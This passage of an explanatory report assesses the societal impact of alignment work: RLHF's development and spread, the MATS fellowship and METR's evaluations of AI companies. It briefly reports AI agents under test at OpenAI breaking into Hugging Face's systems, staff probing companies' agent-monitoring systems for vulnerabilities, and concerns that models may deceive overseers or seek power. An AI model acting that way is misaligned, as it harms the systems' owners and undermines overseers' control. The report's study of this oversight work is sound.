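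In 2025 and 2026, RLHF was one of several methods that companies applied after a model's initial training on text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) had introduced a way to train models on the same comparisons without reinforcement learning. Companies also rewarded models for results that software can check, such as code that passes its tests, and used AI models to give some of the feedback. Companies publish too little about their newest models for outsiders to tell how much human comparisons still contribute.

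### Papers, employers and job moves

The table lists the main documented links between the people who developed RLHF and the organisations they worked for. The last column is an interpretation, since none of these people described their work in SIAMPI's terms.

| Date | Interaction | Did it carry the technique? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Two authors at OpenAI, three at DeepMind and one who lists no employer publish a joint paper | Yes, both companies now employed people who had worked on it |
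| 2018 to 2022 | Irving, Christiano, Leike and Ryan Lowe lead successive work on it at OpenAI | Yes, between colleagues |
| September 2019 | OpenAI's team publishes its language model results and code | Yes, to anyone who used them |
| Between 2019 and 2021 | Irving moves from OpenAI to DeepMind | Not shown, and DeepMind already knew it |
| January 2021 | Christiano leaves OpenAI, then founds a nonprofit | No, he turned to theory |
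| Early 2021 | Leike moves from DeepMind to OpenAI | Yes, he took over the team that used it |
| By March 2022 | Amanda Askell, a co-author of the 2022 paper, moves from OpenAI to Anthropic | Plausible, but the move alone doesn't show it |
| May 2024 | Leike moves from OpenAI to Anthropic | Not shown, and he announced other topics |
| By January 2025 | Christiano works for the US government | No, he worked on model evaluation |
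| September 2026 | Christiano joins the OpenAI Foundation's board | No, his role is oversight |

Leike's move to OpenAI is the best documented case of a person carrying the technique from one organization to another. He had worked at DeepMind for four years on human feedback and on an extension in which AI systems help people to judge, according to the introduction to his interview in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He then took over the team that Christiano was leaving and became one of the two team leads on the 2022 paper. OpenAI already knew about RLHF because it had helped to develop it, so Leike's contribution was experience and continuity.

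His move to Anthropic is different because Anthropic already used RLHF when he arrived. Fortune (2024) quoted his announcement that his new team would work on scalable oversight (helping people to supervise AI on tasks they can't easily judge), weak-to-strong generalization (training strong models with weaker supervisors) and automated alignment research. These topics build on experience with human feedback.

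Askell's move is harder to classify. A footnote in the 2022 paper lists Anthropic as her new employer but not her role there. A critic who commented on Christiano's essay thought that Anthropic had its own RLHF system and that its staff were largely the same people as OpenAI's. Former OpenAI staff therefore probably brought the technique with them as a group, but an assessor would need to know who built Anthropic's system to show that any one of them did.

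Christiano's job changes mostly took him away from RLHF. In *Announcing the Alignment Research Center*, Christiano (2021) described his new nonprofit as focused on theoretical research, though he hoped AI companies would eventually use its results. He was also a technical adviser and board member at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models (METR, *Paul Christiano*). At the US government's AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, he worked on model evaluation and ways to reduce risks.

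The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, mentioned his work on RLHF when it announced his appointment to its board. His reputation from that work may have helped him get the position, but that would not be a transfer of knowledge. His contacts will also be limited because, according to the announcement, as a government adviser he will recuse himself from matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

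A count of job moves would treat all of these as equal, but only Leike's first move comes with direct evidence of work on RLHF both before and after it. An assessor has to find out what people did in their new jobs, as with the graduates the Dutch forensic software company hired.

### Researchers who are their own users

SIAMPI defined an interaction as an exchange between researchers and people outside the research group. OpenAI's researchers developed RLHF, some of them began to apply it to products, and their employer sold the result. The technique could reach customers without the researchers meeting an outside partner. The 2017 paper linked two companies, but its authors worked in the same field, and researchers count as stakeholders only if they work in other fields. Under a strict reading, the collaboration that established RLHF at two AI companies was therefore not a productive interaction.

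An assessor could instead draw the boundary around the alignment team and treat product staff as stakeholders. This would suit a company with separate research and product departments. But at OpenAI, according to Christiano's essay, members of the research team started the production work themselves, and a separate team under Lowe later grew out of it. The people doing production work therefore already had the research team's knowledge before the two teams separated.

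The contractors and customers were more clearly outsiders. OpenAI paid the contractors, which is a financial interaction, and its researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room, which is a direct one. Customers contributed prompts through a test page with a notice that OpenAI might use their data for training. An assessor could document these contacts in detail and still miss OpenAI's internal decision to make InstructGPT the default.

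These outsiders also had unequal influence. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and that the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Customers had joined from a waitlist that began with OpenAI's employees, which favoured people in the employees' networks. The broader public had no direct say, much as the patient organisations had little influence on Dutch health research.

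Societal impact is easier to find than the interactions behind it. A programmer who builds a service on InstructGPT, or a student who starts using ChatGPT for homework, has changed what they do. SIAMPI accepted "first-round uptake" as impact in nanoscience, where a chip company that adopts a university's design has independently judged it useful. Such uptake is less informative when OpenAI adopts its own team's method, because the people who judge the method may also have invented it.

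An assessor would need product plans and interviews with the managers who approved them to trace the path inside the company. Christiano's essay supplies some of the missing information, but he wrote it from memory and to defend his own work.

### Did it help alignment or hasten commercial AI?

Christiano argued that the work was good because it made later alignment research possible. Before 2017, he wrote, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in the harder problems that would remain if it worked. For example, a model might learn to give answers that look right to people but are wrong, or might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. Once the simple version existed, researchers could study its failures in real systems and try to improve on it. One proposed improvement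 is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

Ouyang and colleagues also described RLHF as a building block for several proposals to align systems more capable than people. But in the discussion below his essay, Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up research had not worked well with models of GPT-3's generation. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than those they turned out to need. He thought the most compelling argument against the work having had much impact was that researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime. This concession is serious because it weakens the case for the work's benefits without reducing any harm.

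The main criticism of the work is that it made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. The critic who commented on Anthropic's staff attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. He guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly because it started a race between Google and Microsoft. Another comment cited a UBS estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch.

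Christiano attributed ChatGPT's effect more to the product than to the training method. ChatGPT could hold a conversation, anyone could easily try it, and the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought a model trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

The 2022 paper casts some doubt on that last claim. In about 73% of comparisons, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a version of the same size that had only learned to imitate their examples. That is a clear advantage, but the preferences may have been slight, and OpenAI had trained the model to produce answers that contractors like these would prefer. The figure doesn't show how many users or investors OpenAI would have lost with the imitation version.

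People in the discussion also looked for evidence in released products, but neither of their two examples isolates the effect of RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested modest differences between two OpenAI models, one with RLHF and one without. Others pointed out that OpenAI might have changed the newer model in other ways. The critic then cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which behaved badly in early 2023 and which he believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. He based that belief on another writer's guess, and someone replied that poor training data had caused the bad behavior instead.

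The two sides' estimates differed less than their conclusions did. Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT might have raised investment by $10 billion if the total was $200 billion to $500 billion, an increase of 2% to 5%. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed the arrival of AI with general human abilities by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to 16 weeks, because he thought much of the new money would go directly towards developing such AI. These are guesses about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, and the critic attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up the arrival of such AI by a few days.

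Even a precise number of weeks would not settle the dispute, because someone would still have to weigh it against the value of the alignment research. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that alignment remained difficult and that there was a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term. According to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he also warned in the statement that reinforcement learning could encourage AI agents to seek power and conceal what they do. His warning shows that early work on RLHF did not solve the problem, but it leaves open whether the situation would have been better or worse without that work.

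### How soon others would have done it

Both sides' claims depend on when someone else would have introduced RLHF. If another team would have done so a few months later, the early work did little to help alignment research or to hasten commercial AI. One commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI.

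Christiano replied that doing something sooner and differently matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that any harm had to be weighed against the benefits. Both points are correct, and the effects of an earlier start need not cancel out. Alignment researchers could have gained experience with RLHF while it still had little commercial value. But for language models, this head start lasted only a little over two years, from the 2019 paper until InstructGPT became the default.

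Christiano cited John Schulman, an OpenAI researcher who specialised in reinforcement learning, as evidence that others would have developed RLHF. He believed Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and thought Schulman would have found RLHF or something equally good. The critic objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if convinced that it would speed up commercial AI. The critic said RLHF teams at organisations without ties to Christiano would be more persuasive evidence.

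A record of interactions can help apply that test. OpenAI and DeepMind wrote the 2017 paper together, and Anthropic employed at least one author of the 2022 paper by the time it appeared. Adoption by any of these three is therefore weak evidence of what an unconnected company would have done. A company without such links would be a better comparison, but its staff could still have read the papers. The earlier experiments that Christiano and colleagues cited show that the basic idea was available to others, but they don't show when anyone would have tried it on a large language model.

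The missing date cannot be worked out from the record, because nobody can observe the AI industry without the 2017 paper. The grass fire campaign in Wales, by contrast, could be compared with a similar town nearby. The record also cannot show whether the impact was good, because SIAMPI counts any change in stakeholders' behaviour that research contributed to. Christiano and his critic could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about whether he should have done the work.

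## The MATS research training programme

MATS, formerly short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is a fellowship programme that trains people in alignment research and related work on AI policy and security. Fellows spend about three months on a project under an experienced researcher. They publish papers, but the programme mainly produces people who can go on to work in the field. SIAMPI had no track for people who change jobs, so an assessor of MATS needs a separate theory of what a training programme produces.

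### How the programme works

MATS is an independent charity with offices in Berkeley and London. According to its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 people have taken part in the programme since late 2021. In 2026 MATS added an autumn cohort as part of a move to three cohorts a year.

For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS asks applicants for their background, short written answers and two referees, and gives them a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants can choose among seven tracks, which include machine learning experiments, theory, policy, biosecurity and founding new organisations. Those applying for the experimental track also take standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill. Mentors then review the applications to their own projects, often with interviews or work tests, and rank the people they want. A final matching process uses both these rankings and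 the applicants' preferences.

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, according to an unsigned MATS analysis. A language model screened out those clearly below a minimum standard. About 600 applicants reached the mentors, and MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants.

MATS gives Winter 2027 fellows $6,400 a month and covers their housing, meals and travel. Those on technical tracks also get up to $16,000 a month for computing. Fellows can then apply for another six to 12 months of funded research. Much of the money has come from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records two grants from June 2024 totalling $3,382,029.

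### Mentoring as an interaction

Mentoring is a direct interaction in SIAMPI's terms. In the summer of 2025, 57 mentors supervised 98 fellows for ten weeks, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. Many mentors work for AI companies, so knowledge often passes from a company's researcher to a fellow, whereas SIAMPI mostly traced it from researchers to users.

As at OpenAI, whether this contact has societal impact depends on where the assessor draws the boundary of the research group. A fellow's decision to take up alignment research because of a mentor already counts as societal impact if fellows are stakeholders of the programme, but not if they are members of the research group.

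The boundary matters even more for contact among fellows, which an assessor who treats fellows as insiders would leave out. This contact may have contributed as much as the mentoring. In a 2024 MATS survey, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the alignment organisation Apollo Research after his fellowship, told MATS that Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without the programme, because it let the founders get to know each other and see each other's work.

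### What alumni do afterwards

MATS says that 75% of people who finished the programme before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It does not say how it defines such work or how many people it could trace. In 2025, MATS put the figure at 80% for those who finished before 2025, with more than 200 at employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. It also said that 10% had co-founded organisations that were still active. The fall from 80% to 75% could reflect worse prospects for recent alumni or a different way of counting.

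The latest survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. The unsigned analysis says that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, but gives no response rate. A January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, put the number of alumni at 446. If MATS invited roughly that many, about 28% replied.

When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 respondents named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills were the most common single answer. The analysis concludes that people named them less often than connections and credentials, which is true only if the last three answers are added together. Its employment figures look less reliable. According to them, all 18 respondents from one cohort were at a leading AI company and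 94% of the same people were at an AI safety organisation, which makes sense only if the two categories overlap almost completely.

The 2024 survey is older but has a known response rate. Its 72 respondents were 46% of the approximately 157 alumni of the first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning in alignment or in AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they are misaligned. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. These two groups, about 56 people in total, made up 78% of respondents but only 36% of all alumni. The true share of alumni working in the field was probably much higher than 36%, but people who had left alignment had less reason to answer.

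Among alumni who had got past the first round of a job application, 49% said the programme had improved their skills, 38% said it had given them credentials that employers recognised, and 8% said it had not helped. Of all respondents, 63% had met a research collaborator. MATS also reports that 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" is a weak claim.

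Some of the effects were negative. One respondent thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in a previous job. Another came away feeling out of place in the field and became less involved in it.

### Assessments by others

Outsiders have published little about the effects of MATS. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by the consultancy Arb Research, estimates that 5–10% of participants in that shorter, introductory programme plausibly became researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. Arb could find no such estimate for MATS.

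Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, replied that the two programmes should be compared with different alternatives. MATS was then accepting about 15% of applicants, and many of those it rejected were already proficient researchers or engineers. He thought that without MATS, junior researchers would apply for funding and move to a research hub in the hope of finding a mentor. If he is right, the programme mostly makes people better or faster at work they would have tried to do anyway, and a count of new researchers would not measure that improvement.

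*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by Asya, a member of the team that funds MATS, reports on a 2023 survey of people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Only six of the 329 respondents listed MATS among the four main influences on their careers, compared with 82 who listed a university group. This is only weak evidence against MATS, because the programme was less than two years old at the start of 2023 and most respondents had probably never had the chance to take part.

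Asya also interviewed Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control. He said MATS looked at least competitive with Redwood as a way to increase technical safety research. He knows the field well, but Redwood supplies mentors to MATS and has hired its alumni, so he is not an independent judge, and neither is the funder.

### Skills and contacts as results

*Scientific and technical human capital* (Bozeman, Dietz and Gaughan, 2001) proposes a way to evaluate research programmes that suits MATS better than SIAMPI's three tracks. Evaluators would pay less attention to separate products, such as papers, and more to researchers' careers and continuing ability to contribute. Scientific and technical human capital includes formal knowledge, know-how that people learn by doing, and the professional contacts they draw on. An increase in any of these counts as a result even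 before anyone uses it.

Nina Panickssery was a fellow in the summer of 2023, mentored by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. According to MATS, her fellowship led to a paper on steering the behaviour of a language model, and she then joined Anthropic as a research scientist. An assessor could record her hiring in four ways.

| View of the hire | What the assessor records | Evidence needed |
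|---|---|---|
| Contact | A direct interaction between the programme and Anthropic | Someone at either one later acted differently because of it |
| Carrier of knowledge | An indirect interaction, with her in the role of a report | Anthropic used something she had learnt or developed as a fellow |
| Impact | A change in Anthropic's behaviour, because it hired her | Anthropic would not have hired her without the fellowship |
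| Human capital | A later use of skills and contacts she gained as a fellow | Her abilities and contacts before and after the fellowship |

Treating the hire itself as the impact is the least useful choice, because every university whose graduates find jobs could claim the same. The carrier view is stricter, but it leaves out what a researcher contributes after she is hired, as it did for the graduates at the Dutch forensic software company. Panickssery has since mentored MATS fellows herself. The human capital view covers this best, because she uses what she gained when she trains others.

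This view requires data on whole careers. Bozeman and Rogers, in *Assessing Economic and Social Impacts of Basic Research*, described a programme that collected researchers' CVs and coded their jobs, grants, papers and patents, which took hundreds of hours. One of their studies found that, among 443 academic scientists, those with more collaborators published more papers, but the link disappeared when the analysts divided each paper among its authors. MATS advertises more than 220 publications, and this count could likewise partly reflect the number of co-authors.

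The theory doesn't account for whether the skills serve a good purpose. A fellow who learns to train language models gains the same human capital whether she later uses it to detect deception or to build a more capable model. Applying the theory also requires a comparison with what fellows would have learnt elsewhere.

### From 80 alumni to 20

An invented example shows how much the counterfactual matters. Suppose a programme has 100 alumni and 80 now work in alignment. Of those 80, 50 would have done so without the programme. The other 30 owe their careers in the field to it, but ten of them got jobs that would otherwise have gone to equally able candidates, who then left the field. If everyone stays for five years, the credit shrinks as follows:

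| Step | People credited | Years of work credited |
|---|---|---|
| All alumni in the field | 80 | 400 |
| Without those who would have joined anyway | 30 | 150 |
| Without those who displaced someone equally able | 20 | 100 |

The 80% figure is accurate at every step, but the field has gained only 20 people. If displacement had affected 20 of the 30 instead of ten, the field would have gained ten.

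Including Kidd's argument about speed raises the estimate. If the 50 who would have joined anyway each started six months sooner, and displaced nobody by doing so, the programme gets credit for another 25 years of work, bringing the total to 125. The calculation still leaves out any improvement in the quality of their work, which may be the larger benefit, and people who would have worked in alignment if the programme had not discouraged them.

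Nobody has published these numbers for MATS. Before the 2024 survey, MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done instead. With multiple answers allowed, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said a job at a technology company outside alignment. These answers suggest that some people would have stayed in the field and others would not, but participants were guessing what they would have done.

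Displacement depends on what limits hiring. If an organisation has money for more researchers but cannot find good ones, a new alumnus fills a post that would otherwise stay empty. If it has five good applicants for one post, hiring the alumnus adds little. MATS says the field is short of talent. But one respondent to its 2024 survey, who had applied for AI safety jobs for years, had begun to doubt that being hired would make much difference. This suggests that at least some posts had plenty of applicants.

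MATS could estimate part of the effect from its own admissions records. Mentors rank their applicants, and some who just miss an offer go on a waiting list. If 70% of those who barely got in were working in alignment three years later, compared with 50% of those who barely missed, the programme probably raised such applicants' chance of working in the field by about 20 percentage points. This comparison would not rule out displacement, because the successful applicants might have taken jobs that people on the waiting list would otherwise have got. An assessor would also have to ask employers who their second choice had been and find out what that person did instead.

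### A job at an AI company

Even a correct count of additional researchers does not measure the value of a job at an AI company. One argument for these jobs is that they bring knowledge of alignment to where the models are built. One respondent to the 2024 survey was about to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic, and expected the work to inform the company's safety research and its policies on developing larger models. An independent researcher with the same idea would have to persuade the company from outside.

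On the unfavourable reading, independent research loses a capable person, who may end up making AI more powerful. Three alumni from the first four programmes told MATS that they worked on capabilities. Two described jobs at Anthropic in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, so the "capabilities" label does not always fit. Three is a small number, but it may be an undercount, because alumni who had moved to capabilities work may have been less willing to tell an alignment programme about it. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* thought it would be good if recent recruitment efforts produced few new employees for AI companies.

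An assessor cannot determine which reading is right from the company's name or a job title. Someone on an alignment team may develop a method that mainly makes a product more attractive, as critics of RLHF argue happened at OpenAI.

MATS wrote in 2024 that it was researching where every alumnus worked, mostly from public information. To distinguish the two readings, it would also need to know what they did there. It could ask alumni one, three and five years after they were hired which team they were on and how they divided their time between alignment and capabilities. It could also ask them to name a specific decision their work had changed, such as a delayed release or a new test before release, and check the answer with a colleague. The favourable reading would gain support if most stayed in alignment and could name such decisions, while the unfavourable reading would be more plausible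 if many moved to capabilities teams within a few years or could name only improvements to products.

MATS would also have to find out what these people gave up. If a fellow had been leading an independent project and it ended when she left, the field's loss has to be weighed against the benefit of her new job. The loss was much smaller if her collaborators finished the project without her.

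## METR's advice and model evaluations for AI companies

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and advises AI companies on the risks. It began as ARC Evals, a team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023 as it became independent. Unlike the researchers who developed RLHF at OpenAI, METR's staff work outside the companies that use their results. Their meetings with company staff therefore fit SIAMPI's definition of a direct interaction, although neither side uses that term. METR and the companies keep many of these contacts confidential, which is the main difficulty for an assessor.

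### A proposal and its first adopter

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each AI company state how capable its models can become before its protective measures no longer suffice, and when it would have to stop deploying or developing them. In one example, a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The company would have to prevent users from getting that help and protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. If it couldn't prevent the misuse, it would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. If it couldn't secure the weights, it would also have to stop developing further models with that ability.

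Anthropic announced its first policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published the proposal on 26 September, so it can't have got the idea from the published version. It more likely got the idea through private contact, since METR wrote that it had been consulting with several parties. In its announcement, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its "key insights and expertise" and said that ARC Evals' framework had "inspired our approach". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described its commitments as in the spirit of the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and also mentioned emerging government policy.

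Anthropic, the stakeholder here, credited ARC Evals in writing when it adopted the policy. This is better evidence than SIAMPI usually had, because an assessor doesn't have to rely on an interview years later. But companies also thank people out of courtesy, and naming an outside nonprofit probably made the policy more credible. An assessor also can't tell from the thanks which clauses came from ARC Evals or what Anthropic would have written without it.

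Christiano was also one of the first five trustees of a body that would come to elect most of Anthropic's board, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. A trustee can advise a company privately, so he could have influenced Anthropic through this position, but holding it isn't evidence that he used it to promote the policy.

| Link | What documents show | What only insiders could confirm |
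|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals and Anthropic | Anthropic's thanks, and a policy similar to the proposal | Who suggested the policy, and which clauses came from ARC Evals |
| Christiano and Anthropic | His position as a trustee | Whether he discussed the policy in that role |
| METR and later adopters | METR's statement that it advised developers, and the policies they published | Which companies it advised, and what they changed as a result |

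### How the policies spread

Other companies followed, and by February 2025 METR listed published policies from eight companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It later analysed what twelve such policies had in common. METR says on its website that many developers have adopted policies built on its idea. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR has advised developers on these policies, but does not name the companies.

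The later adopters had other reasons to write a policy. In October 2023 the British government published a list of best practices for what it called responsible capability scaling. *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, compares that list with Anthropic's policy. Anthropic was also promoting the idea, and said in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it would like all developers of the most advanced models to adopt such policies. A company that published its policy a year later might have been responding to METR, a competitor, the British government or all three.

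These causes were also connected. METR's proposal cited a speech by the British technology secretary that discussed responsible scaling, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic quoted ARC's definition in an October 2023 essay, *RSPs are pauses done right*. METR could therefore have influenced companies it never spoke to, through Anthropic's example or the government's guidance. An assessor can show that METR contributed to Anthropic's policy. METR plausibly contributed to the other companies' policies too, but establishing that would require interviews with the people who wrote each one.

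The effects may extend to legislation. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. METR had hoped for something like this because it expected voluntary policies to be insufficient and wanted them to give regulators practice. However, legislators could have arrived at similar rules without METR, and each step between METR's work and a law makes METR's share of the credit harder to estimate.

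### A pledge that lasted until 2026

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or to delay releasing them, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures they required. It considered this pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped the pledge, partly because an executive thought that commitments by one company made little sense while its competitors rushed ahead.

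METR had anticipated this problem. In its 2023 proposal, METR wrote that a developer might sometimes continue scaling if rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its employees, board and governments that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's reasoning resembles the first part of this exception. An assessor would have to check whether the company also met the other conditions before calling the revision an application of METR's advice rather than a departure from it.

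The date of the assessment therefore matters a great deal, even though the 2023 conversations being assessed are the same. In 2024 an assessor would have found that a company had promised to pause under certain conditions and had credited METR's team with inspiring the policy. This would have been one of the clearest impacts in alignment research. By the end of 2025 the case would have looked even stronger, because more companies had published policies. In March 2026 the assessor would have found that the first adopter had withdrawn its most notable commitment.

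The method has no rule for changes that don't last. Adopting the pledge counts as a change in behaviour under SIAMPI's definition, even though the pledge was later withdrawn. An assessor could avoid a misleading verdict by recording when each change began and ended, and could also check whether the pledge ever delayed a model. If it did, METR contributed to a delay as well as a promise. If the pledge never affected a decision, its impact was probably small even while it was in force.

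Anthropic kept or expanded other parts of the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a section on external review, with rules for choosing reviewers and giving them access. METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, so this section made an existing practice part of the policy. Anthropic had issued three further versions by 26 May 2026, so a study that refers to "Anthropic's policy" without a version number soon becomes hard to interpret.

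### Testing models and reviewing drafts

METR's other main way to influence companies is model evaluation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with the models' developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested without the developers' involvement. METR can therefore test some models without the developer's permission, but it needs the companies to give it access to unreleased ones.

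In its early partnerships, METR received non-public access and computing credits from companies but did not yet have formal arrangements with them, according to a METR statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Access later improved. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had given outside testers of its o3 model early versions as well as the candidates for release. Early access matters because a company can still change a model in response to a finding.

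Companies that gave METR more access did not always give it more freedom to publish. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could read its raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results (METR, 2026). An assessor can use the post to establish what access METR had, but the post may leave out findings or disagreements that OpenAI did not want published.

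METR also comments on companies' safety reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed another report, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic still let METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before release that September, and METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in the autumn.

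Commenting on private drafts is a promising way for METR to influence a company, because the company can still change them. As with the consultations at the Dutch health institute NIVEL, an assessor would need the early drafts to measure that influence. The published version alone wouldn't be enough, because Anthropic's staff may have objected to the same passages as METR.

Three other pieces of work come closer to what SIAMPI's third step requires. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes an October 2025 summary of its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, along with OpenAI's follow-up. This puts the advice and the response in one public record, which is rare. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee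 and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI in October. The vulnerabilities are research results, and the impact would be the repairs, which an assessor could date and check against the companies' security records.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the arrangement in unusual detail. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

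OpenAI set the scope of METR's work, which excluded the company's own investigation process and its plans to fix the problems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the investigation period as 7 to 13 July. METR wrote that the period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it read dated from 7 July or later. METR could publish the general terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. For example, METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public report to 30.

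The investigation led OpenAI, the stakeholder, to make one small change that an assessor can follow closely. METR had planned a single visit. In its first private report, it raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and OpenAI invited the researchers back to clarify them. METR pointed out in its second report that the data was incomplete, and within days OpenAI invited the researchers again and provided a fuller set of transcripts. Outsiders know this only because METR described it in a footnote.

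It is harder to tell what OpenAI did with the findings. METR wrote that they partly informed OpenAI's report, published the same day. This shows that OpenAI used the findings, but METR did not see the report before publication and did not examine OpenAI's remedies. OpenAI was also investigating the incident itself, so it might have reached the same conclusions anyway. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony about the incident to the US Senate in September, which gave the work another possible route to impact.

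OpenAI also influenced METR, which corrected its report and edited the structure, emphasis and tone after receiving the company's comments. Such comments can improve a report's accuracy, but the changes of emphasis can also make it more favourable to the company. An assessor who records only what METR gave OpenAI would miss this influence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. He said the evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

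Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted content.

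METR had published its own proposal for such arrangements only the day before, too late for Anthropic to have taken its terms from that proposal. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication in earlier negotiations, and that Anthropic later became more open. As in 2023, the decisive exchanges therefore probably took place in private before either side published anything. Only the negotiators know which terms METR won and which Anthropic had been willing to offer from the start.

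OpenAI's arrangements followed on 16 November. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the assessors could ask to speak to people beyond the approved list and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. He seems to be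 right, since few employees need approval to talk to a colleague.

The companies' decisions to admit these evaluators count as societal impact if research contributed to them. METR's earlier visits probably helped, because they showed the companies that outsiders could work on their premises and publish a report. But the pledges also followed the Hugging Face attack and public warnings from researchers who had left Anthropic, and OpenAI linked its programme to commitments it had made at the White House. It is too early to know whether the evaluators' findings will change how either company develops its models.

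### Payment and independence

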